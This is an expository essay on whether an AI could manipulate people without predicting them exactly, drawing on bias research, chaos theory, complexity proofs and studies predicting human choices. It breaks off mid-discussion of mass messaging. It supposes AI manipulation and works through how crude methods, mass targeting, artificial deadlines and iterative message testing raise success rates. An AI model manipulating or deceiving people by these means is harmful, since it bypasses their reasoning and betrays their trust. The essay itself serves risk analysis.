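# Influencing people without predicting them: cognitive biases, crude methods and the case for AI manipulation risk

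## The question and the ideas it depends on

Influence without prediction means changing what people believe or do by relying on general patterns in human judgement, without forecasting how any particular person will respond. Examples include a fraudster sending the same email to a million addresses and a shop ending its prices in .99. Such methods are relevant to the unpredictability objection, the argument some writers make that even an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any human could not reliably manipulate people, because nobody can predict people exactly.

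The question involves two claims. The first is that no computer can predict a person exactly, which would mean forecasting what that particular person will do in response to any given input, such as any sentence someone might say to them. The second is that influencing people does not require exact prediction. The claims are compatible, and anyone who accepts both cannot object that people are safe from manipulation simply because they are unpredictable. Defenders of the objection can still reply that a crude method, meaning one that uses a few general regularities and no detailed model of the target, might work too weakly, or on too few people, to count as reliable manipulation. Whether it does is largely a question of evidence, and understanding that evidence requires some terms from psychology, philosophy, computer science and statistics.

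### Biases and mental shortcuts

A heuristic is a mental shortcut, a quick rule that people use to judge or decide. For example, most patients take the tablets their doctor prescribes without reading the clinical trials. Deferring to authority saves them a lot of work and usually gives a good result, because doctors usually know more than their patients. But people who follow this rule are responding to signs of authority, such as a white coat and a confident manner, which someone can adopt without having the knowledge.

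A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgement from a stated standard of accuracy or consistency. A familiar example is anchoring, in which a starting number pulls a later estimate towards it. A shopper may think a jacket is worth more when the tag shows a crossed-out £200 above the £120 price, even if the shop never sold it for £200. Accepting a default can be either a shortcut or a bias. A new employee whose form enrols them in a pension scheme unless they tick a box may well leave the box blank, reasonably guessing that whoever designed the form had thought about it. But if the same employee would also have stayed out of the scheme if that had been the default, their choice depended on the form, which fails a standard of consistency.

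Suppose each person's estimate of some quantity equals the true value, plus a systematic error *b* that everyone shares, plus a personal error that varies at random. Averaging over *n* people shrinks the random part in proportion to 1/√*n* but leaves *b* unchanged. Someone who knows *b* can therefore forecast a large group's average quite well and still be badly wrong about any one member.

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) shaped the modern study of cognitive biases. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people replace hard questions about probability and quantity with easier ones. People judge whether someone belongs to a group by how closely that person resembles its typical member, and how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They estimate numbers by adjusting from a starting point, and usually adjust too little.

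Their best-known experiment tested that last habit. The experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in groups that saw a 10 and 45 in groups that saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished arithmetic. Given five seconds, school students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while students who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The experimenters did not need to know anything about individual participants to produce these gaps, and they could not have told from the medians what any one participant answered.

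Tversky and Kahneman called the shortcuts generally "quite useful" and compared them to the way people judge distance. Objects that look blurred are usually further away, so blur is a fair guide to distance, but on a hazy day the same rule leads people to overestimate distances.

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that researchers in this tradition see too many faults in people's thinking. In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, Gigerenzer (2018) accepts that people make errors, but argues that many supposed biases are random error, or sensible inferences that psychologists have measured against the wrong standard. He thinks a shortcut is good or bad only relative to the environment where people use it, and that many suit theirs well. He also disputes that biases are as fixed as optical illusions. Suppose that 10% of people have a disease, and that a test comes out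 positive for 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who do not. Most people cannot say how likely a person with a positive result is to be ill. The problem is much easier with counts. Of 100 people, 10 are ill, and 9 of them test positive. Of the 90 healthy people, 9 also test positive, so half of those who test positive are ill. In one study that Gigerenzer cites, 21% of 160 gynaecologists solved a similar problem about breast screening when given only percentages, and 87% did so after training in how to turn percentages into counts.

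His evidence on whether biases harm people bears more directly on manipulation. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could in theory become a "money pump", paying a little for each swap indefinitely. Gigerenzer reports that Arkes and colleagues looked through more than 100 studies of such circular preferences and found nobody who could be exploited this way. In studies where people's preferences reversed when the question was asked differently, the reversals largely disappeared once somebody traded against them or gave them financial feedback. He grants that harm may still exist even though studies haven't found evidence of it. The finding is also stronger evidence against repeated exploitation, where the victim can learn, than against a fraud that has to work only once.

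Some of the original findings have also held up poorly. In *The rationality wars*, which he presents as a participant's account, Gigerenzer (2024) recalls that Doyen and colleagues could not reproduce a famous experiment in which words associated with old age made people walk more slowly. So a published bias can't be assumed to be a usable means of influence. But the disagreement over whether shortcuts are faults has little bearing on most of the question about influence, because a rule can suit its ordinary environment very well and still misfire when somebody supplies the cue without what it normally indicates.

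### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is changing someone's beliefs or actions by communication, with or without good reasons. Manipulation is influence that works by exploiting or bypassing a person's reasoning. Deception is deliberately causing someone to believe something false. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, treat manipulation as a kind of persuasion and deception as a special case of manipulation. In their account, rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the target's own scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead defines manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding.

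Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantively revised March 2026) sorts most theories into three families. The first defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, perhaps by staying hidden. This covers hidden framing and subliminal messages but not nagging or guilt trips, which the target can hardly fail to notice. The second defines it as trickery that leaves the target with a false belief or an unwarranted emotion. This covers Iago's treatment of Othello, but again not nagging. The third defines it as pressure short of coercion. An example is a patient who takes a drug only because the doctor will be upset otherwise, which doesn't require anyone to hide or misstate anything. Some philosophers conclude that no single definition will cover all the cases.

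The boundary matters most when a persuader uses only true information. A surgeon can tell a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate. The statements are equivalent, but there is some evidence that patients choose the operation more often when they hear the survival rate. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), an entry in the same encyclopedia, gives a sharper example. John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers truthfully that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks, but doesn't mention that she had a date with him the night before. On the traditional definition of lying, Mary tries to deceive John without lying to him.

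One way to separate such cases is to ask whether the speaker acts as though the conclusion is true, regardless of whether the individual statements are. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) takes this approach, using a definition from Ward and colleagues in which a persuader acts as though the proposition they promote is true and a deceiver does not. Mary is a deceiver by this test. A campaigner who believes in a policy and lists only the facts in its favour counts as a persuader, although a listener who hears nothing else may end up with a distorted picture, and some theorists would still call the selection manipulative. An advantage of the test is that an observer can apply it to a machine by changing its inputs and watching its behaviour, without settling whether the machine has beliefs in the human sense.

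A rule against false statements would not cover Mary's answer or the surgeon's choice of words. A study that counted only lies would miss much of the influence that people worry about, while one that counted every change of mind as manipulation would include people who were persuaded by a good argument. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy" because it includes changes produced by any kind of influence.

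Another difficulty is whether manipulation requires intention. Software that tests many versions of a web page and keeps the one that sells most may end up with a design that people would call manipulative if a human had chosen it on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several responses, including dropping intention from the definition, denying that the software manipulates anyone, and holding its designers responsible for not taking enough care. This choice matters less for the question of whether influence requires prediction, because the software affects its users in the same way whichever response we accept.

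### Intractable problems

A problem is intractable when the computing time needed to solve it grows too fast with the problem's size for any realistic computer. Gigerenzer gives chess as the best-known example, since neither people nor computers can work out the best course of play. Strictly, the term applies to chess on ever larger boards, because the ordinary board is fixed. Intractability usually describes the worst case. No known method quickly finds the shortest round trip through every possible list of towns, but software often finds it for the lists that delivery firms actually have. The label may also apply only to exact answers. Chess programs beat the best human players, although none of them computes perfect play. For many calculations with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, Gigerenzer notes that even approximate answers are intractable.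 We can therefore conclude little from a proof that a task is intractable until we know which inputs it covers and how accurate the answer has to be.

### Measuring influence

To tell whether a message influenced people, researchers need to know what those people would have thought or done without it. They cannot observe this for any individual, so they randomly assign people to receive the message or to join a control group that does not. The average effect is the difference in mean outcome between the two groups. Researchers often state it in percentage points (pp), the unit of difference between two percentages or between two positions on a 0 to 100 scale. A rise from 40% to 45% is 5 pp, although the relative increase is one eighth.

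The meaning of the result depends on what the control group receives. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked with an AI model instructed to argue for one side, while the control group turned over cards with information that the researchers had also slanted towards one side. Participants stated a belief on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation or the cards. The studies therefore compare a conversation with one-sided reading, and the difference may be smaller than it would be if the control group had received no information.

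The hit rate is the share of targets who do what the influencer wants, and it can differ greatly from the average effect. If 30% of people who receive a coupon buy the product, and 29% of a control group buy it without one, the hit rate is 30% but the average effect is only 1 percentage point. For fraud the two are nearly equal, because almost nobody sends money to a stranger unprompted. A fraudster who gets payments from 100 people out of a million has a hit rate of 0.01% and may still make a good living.

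Researchers can also mislead themselves by testing many outcomes and reporting only the one that came out well. Preregistration guards against this by having them publish their hypothesis, sample size and method of analysis before they collect the data, so that readers can compare the plan with the result.

In an invented example, a campaign randomly assigns 1,000 people to receive a message and another 1,000 to a control group that receives nothing, then asks everyone whether they support a new bus lane. In the message group 450 people (45%) say yes, compared with 400 (40%) in the control group, so the average effect is 5 percentage points (pp). Chance could account for some of that gap. With groups of this size the standard error is about 2.2 pp, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 9.3 pp. With ten times as many people in each group and the same percentages, the interval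 would narrow to about 3.6 to 6.4 pp.

However large the groups are, nobody can identify the people whose answers the message changed, because each recipient answered only after receiving it, and what they would have said without it is unknown. Even the number of these people is uncertain. The message might have won over 50 of the 1,000 recipients and put off nobody, or won over 150 and put off 100. If the two percentages are exact, the share won over could be anywhere from 5% to 45%, with the share put off always 5 percentage points smaller. Surveying everyone before and after the message would help somewhat, but people also change their answers between surveys for unrelated reasons.

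## Limits on predicting an individual person

Several lines of work suggest that predicting a person exactly is impossible, or at least far out of reach. Chaos limits how far ahead some physical systems can be forecast, and parts of the brain appear to be chaotic. Computer scientists have proved that some formal versions of reading another person's mind are intractable. A more speculative argument from quantum physics holds that some human choices might be unpredictable even in principle. Researchers have also tried to predict people's lives and answers, with modest success for individuals and much more for groups.

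### Chaos

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything at one instant, and could therefore calculate the entire future. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos rules this out even for an AI with unlimited memory and computing power. A system is chaotic when small differences in its starting state grow exponentially, so two copies that begin almost identically soon behave quite differently, even though both follow exact laws.

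Laplace's intelligence would therefore need a perfect measurement of the present, because an approximate one doesn't give even an approximate picture of the distant future. No real forecaster can make a perfect measurement. Instruments have finite precision, and heat and quantum effects disturb everything at small scales. Calculations also add rounding errors. In Heninger and Johnson's main example, the weather, simulations are useful for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate.

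A short calculation shows why better instruments help so little. Suppose a forecaster measures the state of a system with a small initial error δ, and the forecast stays useful until the error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. On average, the error after time *t* is

δ e^(λ*t*)

where e is about 2.718 and λ, the largest Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which small errors grow. The forecast fails at the time *T* when δ e^(λ*T*) = Δ. Dividing both sides by δ and taking natural logarithms gives the forecast horizon:

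*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, derive the same formula and note that the horizon depends mainly on λ, because the logarithm makes the influence of δ and Δ very weak. The error doubles every (ln 2)/λ units of time. If a new instrument makes δ a thousand times smaller, the horizon grows by (ln 1000)/λ, or about ten doubling times, since ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024. Another thousandfold improvement adds only about ten more.

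Suppose a system's errors double every second and a forecaster can tolerate an error of 10%. If the first measurement is accurate to 0.1%, the forecast lasts 6.6 seconds. Improving the measurement's accuracy to 0.0001% extends the forecast to 16.6 seconds.

How much chaos limits prediction depends on λ, the rate at which small errors grow. The Solar System is chaotic, but small errors in predicting its motion take about five million years to grow by a factor of e, so astronomers can predict eclipses for centuries. Even if the brain is chaotic, people could still be predictable on the timescales that matter, depending on how fast the errors grow and whether they affect what people do.

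AI Impacts, which published Heninger and Johnson's essay, collects the evidence in a companion page, *Chaos in Humans* (2023). Single neurons can behave chaotically in conditions close to those in a living animal. In small networks of guinea pig neurons, errors double every 5 to 10 milliseconds. In recordings of the whole brain's electrical activity during an epileptic seizure, they double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. By the formula above, measuring that activity a thousand times more precisely would extend a forecast by only three to five seconds.

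But brain activity during a seizure is much simpler than normal. Researchers disagree about whether the irregular patterns in recordings of ordinary brain activity are chaos or noise. Evidence also suggests that nervous systems move in and out of chaos. When experimenters flash a light at the retina fewer than nine times a second, its neurons respond to each flash in the same way. Above nine flashes a second the response repeats only every second flash, above twelve only every fourth, and above fifteen it becomes chaotic. In rabbits, activity in the part of the brain that processes smells is normally chaotic, but it settles into a regular rhythm when the animal encounters a smell it has learned.

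RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) describes a computational analysis by two of the institute's neuroscientists, who propose that chaotic brain activity helps animals estimate probabilities. If so, natural selection could have preserved it. Still, AI Impacts calls the claim that all long-term human behaviour is unpredictable "clearly false", since we can predict some things about people long in advance.

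A forecaster may be sure that a person will stop at the next red light without being able to predict the voltage of one of that person's neurons two seconds ahead. *Predictability in the large* (Aurell, Boffetta and colleagues, 1996) argues that calling a system predictable means little until we specify which feature we want to predict and how large an error we start with. It gives the example of weather, which forecasters can often predict for about ten days, although nobody can predict how the wind will blow at a street corner from one moment to the next. The horizon formula strictly applies only to very small errors. In the turbulent fluids that the paper examines, larger errors grow much more slowly, and the time for which large features stay predictable may be unrelated to λ.

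Having many scales of motion can also make a system harder to predict. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* describes the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's proposal that some fluids have a finite forecast horizon that better measurement cannot extend, because small eddies change faster than large ones. In the standard theory of turbulence, each halving of an eddy's size cuts the time it takes to change to about 63%. If the largest eddies take one day to change, confining the initial error to eddies half that size adds 0.63 days to the forecast, and the next halving adds 0.40 days. Even infinitely many halvings would extend the forecast from one day to only 2.7 days. Selz and Craig's *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* reports that simulations suggest the atmosphere has a limit of this kind, at about two weeks. It is not known whether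 the brain has one.

Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable, but only plausible that the chain of amplification reaches down to single atoms. If some behaviour is unpredictable, they write, that "might" make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate us, especially to gain "precise, long-term control". This is much weaker than the claim that people are safe from manipulation, since a fraudster who wants one bank transfer needs neither precision nor long-term control.

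The AI Impacts essay also says that forecasters can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system when they cannot predict its path. For example, climate records give the usual rainfall for a date next year, but not whether it will rain that day. In some chaotic systems, however, the statistics also drift unpredictably or depend on how the system started. AI Impacts suspects that human chaos is often of this kind. If it is right, even general patterns in one person's behaviour might stop holding at some point, although a forecaster could still measure them again.

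An unpredictable system can sometimes still be controlled. AI Impacts explains that small corrections can steer a chaotic system if they are made faster than its errors grow and act on the same things that the chaos amplifies. If the uncertainty comes from the person's surroundings, an outsider might be able to make those corrections. If it comes from atoms inside the brain, the outsider would have to intervene there more than once a second, so AI Impacts concludes that complete control is impossible. Some readers on the forum LessWrong, replying to *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, thought the standard for prediction was too high. One said it would be "crazy" to expect forecasts of a particular person's exact thoughts hours or days ahead, and another pointed out that ordinary humans already manipulate each other without such forecasts.

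In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala accepts that forecasts of societies, like forecasts of weather, need exponentially more measurements as they reach further ahead. But he argues that the existence of this limit does not show that humans are close to it. An AI could fall far short of exact prediction and still predict people much better than other people can.

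### Computational hardness

Even if a person could be measured perfectly, calculating what they will do would still be a problem. Part of that problem is working out what they want. A woman waving her arm at the kerb may be hailing a taxi, greeting a friend or chasing off a wasp. Most people who see her decide which in well under a second.

Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe proposed a mathematical account of how people do this, called inverse planning. The observer assumes that other people plan more or less rationally, and asks which goal would best explain the plan they seem to be following. In symbols, the observer uses Bayes' rule:

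P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The left-hand side is the probability of a goal given what the person did. It is proportional to how likely someone with that goal is to act this way, multiplied by how common the goal is. Hailing a taxi and swatting at a wasp explain the wave about equally well, so an observer will choose the more common goal, which on a busy street in winter is hailing a taxi.

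This is easy with three candidate goals. But people usually have several goals at once, and each additional candidate goal doubles the number of possible combinations. If a person may or may not hold each of 30 goals, there are 2³⁰ combinations, or slightly more than a billion. A computer could avoid checking them all if the problem had a helpful structure, but nobody knows a method that avoids this in every case.

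Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2014) studied this difficulty in the inverse-planning model in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*. The general problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also give a fast method for thousands of other problems, including the shortest-round-trip problem described earlier. Nearly all computer scientists believe no such method exists. Since people do infer goals quickly, Blokpoel and colleagues looked for features of everyday situations that make the calculation manageable. For instance, the observer may have only a few plausible goals to consider.

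Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues (2011) applied the same approach to communication. In their model, a sender has to choose an action that will convey what they mean, and a receiver has to work out the meaning from that action. Both problems are hard in general. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the difficulty of communication depends on the situation, and that the conditions that make the problems tractable may explain why everyday communication is so fast.

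Reasoning about what people believe, often called theory of mind, raises a different problem. In a well-known test for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. To say where Sally will look for the marble when she returns, a child has to track Sally's false belief separately from the truth. Harder versions require working out what Anne thinks Sally believes, or what a third person who watched through a window thinks Anne thinks.

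*Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2016) formalises reasoning about what other people know and believe. It uses dynamic epistemic logic, which describes how knowledge and belief change when things happen. The model starts with a list of possible situations and a record of which ones each person cannot tell apart. Every event updates the list, and the task is to determine whether a statement such as "Anne knows that Sally doesn't know where the marble is" is true at the end. If somebody is unsure which of two versions of an event took place, the number of situations can double, so after 20 such events the list can be about a million times as long as it was at the start.

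Van de Pol and colleagues proved that this problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are much harder than those in NP. The proof still holds when the model singles out one situation as the real one and uses the standard idealised rules for knowledge. They also examined which parts of the input cause the difficulty, such as the number of people involved. In an ordinary conversation only a few uncertain events matter, so the list of situations stays short.

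These theorems imply that no computer, however intelligent its software, is likely to infer everyone's goals and beliefs correctly in every possible case. But they concern models of something people do every day. Either people solve a different and easier problem, or the cases they meet are mostly easy ones. Either way, the proofs give no reason to expect a computer to do worse than a person, and a skilled human manipulator understands other people's goals well enough to do a lot of damage. The proofs also don't deal directly with forecasting a person's next action, which takes more than knowing their goals and beliefs.

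*"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay published by the venture capital firm Pebblebed, argues that computationally intractable problems limit every possible AI, just as they stop attackers from reading encrypted messages. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because cryptographers deliberately choose problems whose typical cases are hard and discard designs that turn out to have shortcuts. Nobody designed people to be hard to predict, and the essay offers no theorem about predicting or persuading them.

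### Irreducible unpredictability

Despite chaos and computational hardness, a person might still be predictable in principle, given good enough instruments and enough time. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) explores whether some human decisions could be unpredictable in a deeper sense. Aaronson, a computer scientist, presents this as an exercise in model-building. He says he remains sceptical of the model, and claims only that it is coherent and that future evidence could refute it.

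Aaronson is interested in what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can reliably assign a probability at all. He argues that ordinary quantum randomness isn't enough for this. Nobody can say when a particular radioactive atom will decay, but physicists can calculate the probability very accurately. If people were random only in that way, a forecaster could still give each of many people a 70% chance of accepting an offer and find that about 70% of them accept.

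He suggests that it could enter human decisions through what he calls freebits. These are tiny quantum systems whose state goes back to the beginning of the universe, with no larger object along the way that a forecaster could have measured instead. A forecaster couldn't copy a freebit and study the copy because, by a theorem of quantum mechanics, no device can copy an unknown quantum state. The forecaster also couldn't measure the freebit directly without disturbing it.

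A freebit would also have to affect what someone does. In Aaronson's example, an electron in the brain absorbs a single photon, which slightly changes the paths of a few molecules near a channel in the wall of one neuron. The channel opens, the neuron fires, and other neurons fire in turn. For the proposal to work, this would have to happen quickly enough to matter, and the photon would have to leave no other large trace that a forecaster could measure. Nobody knows whether either condition holds.

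It is also unclear whether freebits exist. Aaronson considers radiation left over from the early universe as a possible source, since it reaches all of Earth's surface, but he sees two problems. The radiation set out about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, so any freebits would have had to survive the hot period before that. Someone deep in a mine would also be shielded from it, and so would be predictable while they were there.

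The objection Aaronson takes most seriously concerns a computer program that talks as intelligently as a person and breaks ties between equally good options using the movements of a gerbil in a box. If the gerbil's movements are unpredictable in the required sense, so is the program, but it seems absurd that the program would lose an important kind of freedom if someone unplugged the box. Aaronson replies that the noise in a brain may be inseparable from its thinking, though he admits that this argument is not conclusive.

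Aaronson also replies to what he calls the Advertiser Objection, that people can't be very unpredictable if others manipulate them so easily. He agrees that people are often extremely predictable, and has himself written a simple program that guesses their key presses. He imagines a machine that correctly forecasts most of what people order for dinner, which films they choose and which socks they put on, but regularly fails to foresee the decisions that change their lives. He thinks most people would still feel free. But the machine would be extremely valuable to an advertiser. Even if Aaronson's proposal were true, it would protect people mainly in rare and finely balanced decisions, and it gives no reason to think that a scam or a sales pitch usually depends on such a decision.

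### Tests on real people

The arguments so far concern what is possible in principle. In practice, forecasters fall well short of that because they have too little information about each person.

The largest test of predicting individual lives is the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). The Challenge used a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child around 2000. Researchers around the world received almost 13,000 variables covering the child's first nine years, along with some of the results from age fifteen. They had to predict the remaining results, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and how much material hardship it faced. A total of 160 teams submitted valid predictions, many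 of them using machine learning.

The organisers scored the predictions with a measure called *R*², which compares the squared errors of a forecast with those of someone who guesses the average for every family:

*R*² = 1 − (squared errors of the forecast) / (squared errors of guessing the average)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast no better than guessing the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The 160 teams had thousands of extra variables to work with, but their best entries did only slightly better than a simple four-variable statistical model that used facts about the mother and an earlier measurement of the outcome.

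This is strong evidence that rich survey data doesn't make an individual's life predictable. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg and colleagues, 2024) reports later interviews with some of the families, which pointed to events after the last survey and to influences that no survey had covered. The challenge is less informative about manipulation, because it involved predicting what would happen to a family six years later, whereas a persuader wants to know how someone will respond to a message in the next few minutes and usually sees the response.

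Experiments in psychology are closer to that situation. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Centaur on transcripts of 160 experiments, including gambling games and memory tests, in which about 60,000 people had made more than ten million choices. Centaur then predicted each choice made by people who were not in its training data, using a description of the task and what the person had done so far. It predicted these choices better than existing psychological models in almost every experiment.

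Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with about 57% for the specialised psychological models. These figures combine experiments with different numbers of options, so they aren't simple hit rates. But they show that even a record-setting model is far from exact prediction in laboratory tasks with few possible answers. They also show that a general model can do usefully better than guessing about people who weren't in its training data.

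Other researchers try to imitate specific people. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as if it were that person. The model's answers matched the participants' about 69% of the time. When the participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only about 81% of the time. Park and colleagues therefore describe the simulations as 85% as accurate as the participants were at repeating their own answers.

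Most of that accuracy came from knowing how people of a certain kind tend to answer. When Park and colleagues gave the model only basic demographic facts, such as age, sex and political views, it still scored about 71% on the same scale. Two hours of personal history added about 14 percentage points. The 81% also shows that people are not entirely consistent, so any forecaster who knew only a person's previous answers would still make some errors.

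A larger test was less favourable to individual prediction. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of real people by giving a language model each person's answers to hundreds of earlier questions. They compared the twins with the real people in 19 preregistered studies covering 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a twin's answers and its human's was only about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A typical twin therefore accounted for roughly 4% of the differences between people (the square of the correlation). The detailed personal data helped predict who would score higher or lower than others, but did little to improve predictions of a person's exact answer or the average for the whole group.

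The difference between the two studies comes partly from what they measured. Many survey questions have one popular answer, so a model can often match a person's answer just by choosing the popular one. Doing this does not raise a correlation, which measures only whether the model can tell people apart.

Language models are often better at predicting averages than individuals. Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, asked ChatGPT to play the part of thousands of Americans and rate various social and political groups. Its average ratings were close to those in a large national survey. But its answers varied much less than real people's, the relationships between answers were often wrong, and the results changed with the wording of the prompt and the month it was run. The averages were useful, but they needed checking against real people's answers before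 anyone could rely on them.

Predicting average effects is most useful for influence, because a persuader who knows which of two messages works better on average can send that one to everybody. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could predict such effects. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments from the United States, with more than 100,000 participants and 476 measured effects. They gave GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, the materials from each experiment and asked how people with various demographic profiles would respond. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.85. It was about as high for studies that were unpublished when the model was trained, so the model was not simply reproducing results from its training data.

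A high correlation means the model ranked the effects well, but the predicted sizes could still be wrong. Many of the effects were also changes in what people said in a survey straight after reading something, which may be easier to predict than what they do weeks later. Even so, a language model with no information about the actual participants could forecast much of how an experiment would come out, while the digital twins, which had hundreds of facts about each person, could barely tell those people apart. Averages are easier to predict partly because individual quirks cancel out in a large group.

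The evidence supports the first step of the unpredictability objection. Forecasting exactly what one person will do in response to any input, far into the future, is almost certainly impossible, and current systems fail at much easier versions of the task. But these obstacles don't prevent anyone from estimating the probability that a person will agree to a request, the average response of a large group, or which of two messages will work better. Current language models can do some of this. Whether a manipulator needs exact forecasts, or can use approximations or trial and error instead, is a separate question.

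## Why influence can need less computation than prediction

To predict exactly how a person would respond to any message, a forecaster has to be right about every possible message. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ strings of 20 words, though most of them are gibberish. Someone trying to influence the person needs just one message that is likely enough to produce the response they want. If they don't mind who responds, the message has to work on only a small share of recipients.

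An influencer can also avoid calculating *f* by sending a message and seeing what people do. The target's own brain computes the response, so the influencer only has to observe it, even if the brain is chaotic and inferring goals is intractable in general. Chaos might lead the same person to accept an offer on Monday and refuse it on Tuesday, but the hit rate already includes this variation.

This reply to the unpredictability objection works only if an influencer can find an effective message in a realistic number of attempts. A problem can be hard even if one right input would solve it. For example, a thief needs only one password to open an account, but can't feasibly guess a long random one, because almost every guess fails and a near miss gives no hint of the right answer. People seem different in both respects. Many ordinary requests already work on somebody, and a small change in wording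 often changes the success rate only a little, so an influencer can start with a message that sometimes works and improve it. How much they can improve it is an empirical question about people that can't be settled by a theorem.

Exact prediction would not guarantee influence either. A perfect forecaster might learn that a stubborn man will refuse a request however anyone phrases it.

### Gwern on computational complexity

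In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern examines a broader argument of the same kind. The argument starts from the claim that most tasks an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or worse, so any agent can solve only small versions of them. The best agent would then solve only slightly larger versions than its rivals, gain slightly larger rewards and make little difference in the long run. Gwern was answering writers such as Ramez Naam, who doubted that AI could transform the world quickly. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises, but finds each of the main premises doubtful or false. Although the essay is not about manipulation, four of its points are also relevant to influencing people.

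One reason is that approximate answers are often good enough. Software has found a round trip through 1,904,711 of the world's towns and cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. A persuader can usually settle for much less precision. If the best possible message would work on 4% of people, one that works on 3% still persuades three quarters as many. Even approximate inference can be intractable, but a persuader only has to find out roughly which message works, which may not require inferring anyone's goals.

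Gwern also points out that a problem can be very hard in the worst case but much easier in typical cases. For example, programs have found the exact shortest round trip through as many as 85,900 cities. This helps a fraudster even more than a delivery firm, because the firm has to visit every customer, while the fraudster can ignore anyone who proves difficult. It helps much less when the target is one particular person who is hard to influence.

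An agent can also change the situation to make the problem easier. Warehouse robots don't need to see as well as people do if somebody paints lines on the floor for them to follow. Gwern quotes a remark about the weather usually attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." Similarly, a salesman who asks whether Tuesday or Thursday would suit a customer makes those two answers much easier to give than any other. A fraudster who says that an offer expires in an hour leaves the victim little time to ask a friend. These methods require some control over the situation, which a stranger sending an email mostly lacks.

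Small advantages can also compound. In 2016 the best chess program had a rating that implied an expected score of about 94% per game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Gwern calculates that the program would win about 99.8% of five-game matches, treating the expected score as a chance of winning although a draw counts as half a point. Similarly, a persuader could raise a message's hit rate from 1% to 2.6% through ten successive changes that each increase it by a tenth of its current value. But such gains can't continue forever, and compounding helps only when the persuader can keep going after some failures. If a single failure ends the effort, even a skilled persuader will probably fail eventually.

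Computer scientists find complexity a useful guide to which problems will be difficult in practice, so a hardness proof is some evidence of difficulty. Gwern concludes that complexity theory shows at most that "neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent", and that putting a limit on an AI's abilities requires a much more detailed analysis of how its performance translates into results. But showing that complexity doesn't rule out manipulation is not evidence that any particular method works.

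### Many targets and message testing

Suppose a message has a hit rate *p* and an influencer sends it to *n* people who respond independently. Each person fails to respond with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that at least one responds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With a hit rate of 1% and 1,000 targets, the chance that everybody ignores the message is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. The influencer is therefore almost certain to get at least one success, and will get ten on average. About 300 targets are enough for a 95% chance of at least one success. If the hit rate is 0.01%, the influencer needs about 30,000 targets for the same chance, which is still a small number for email.

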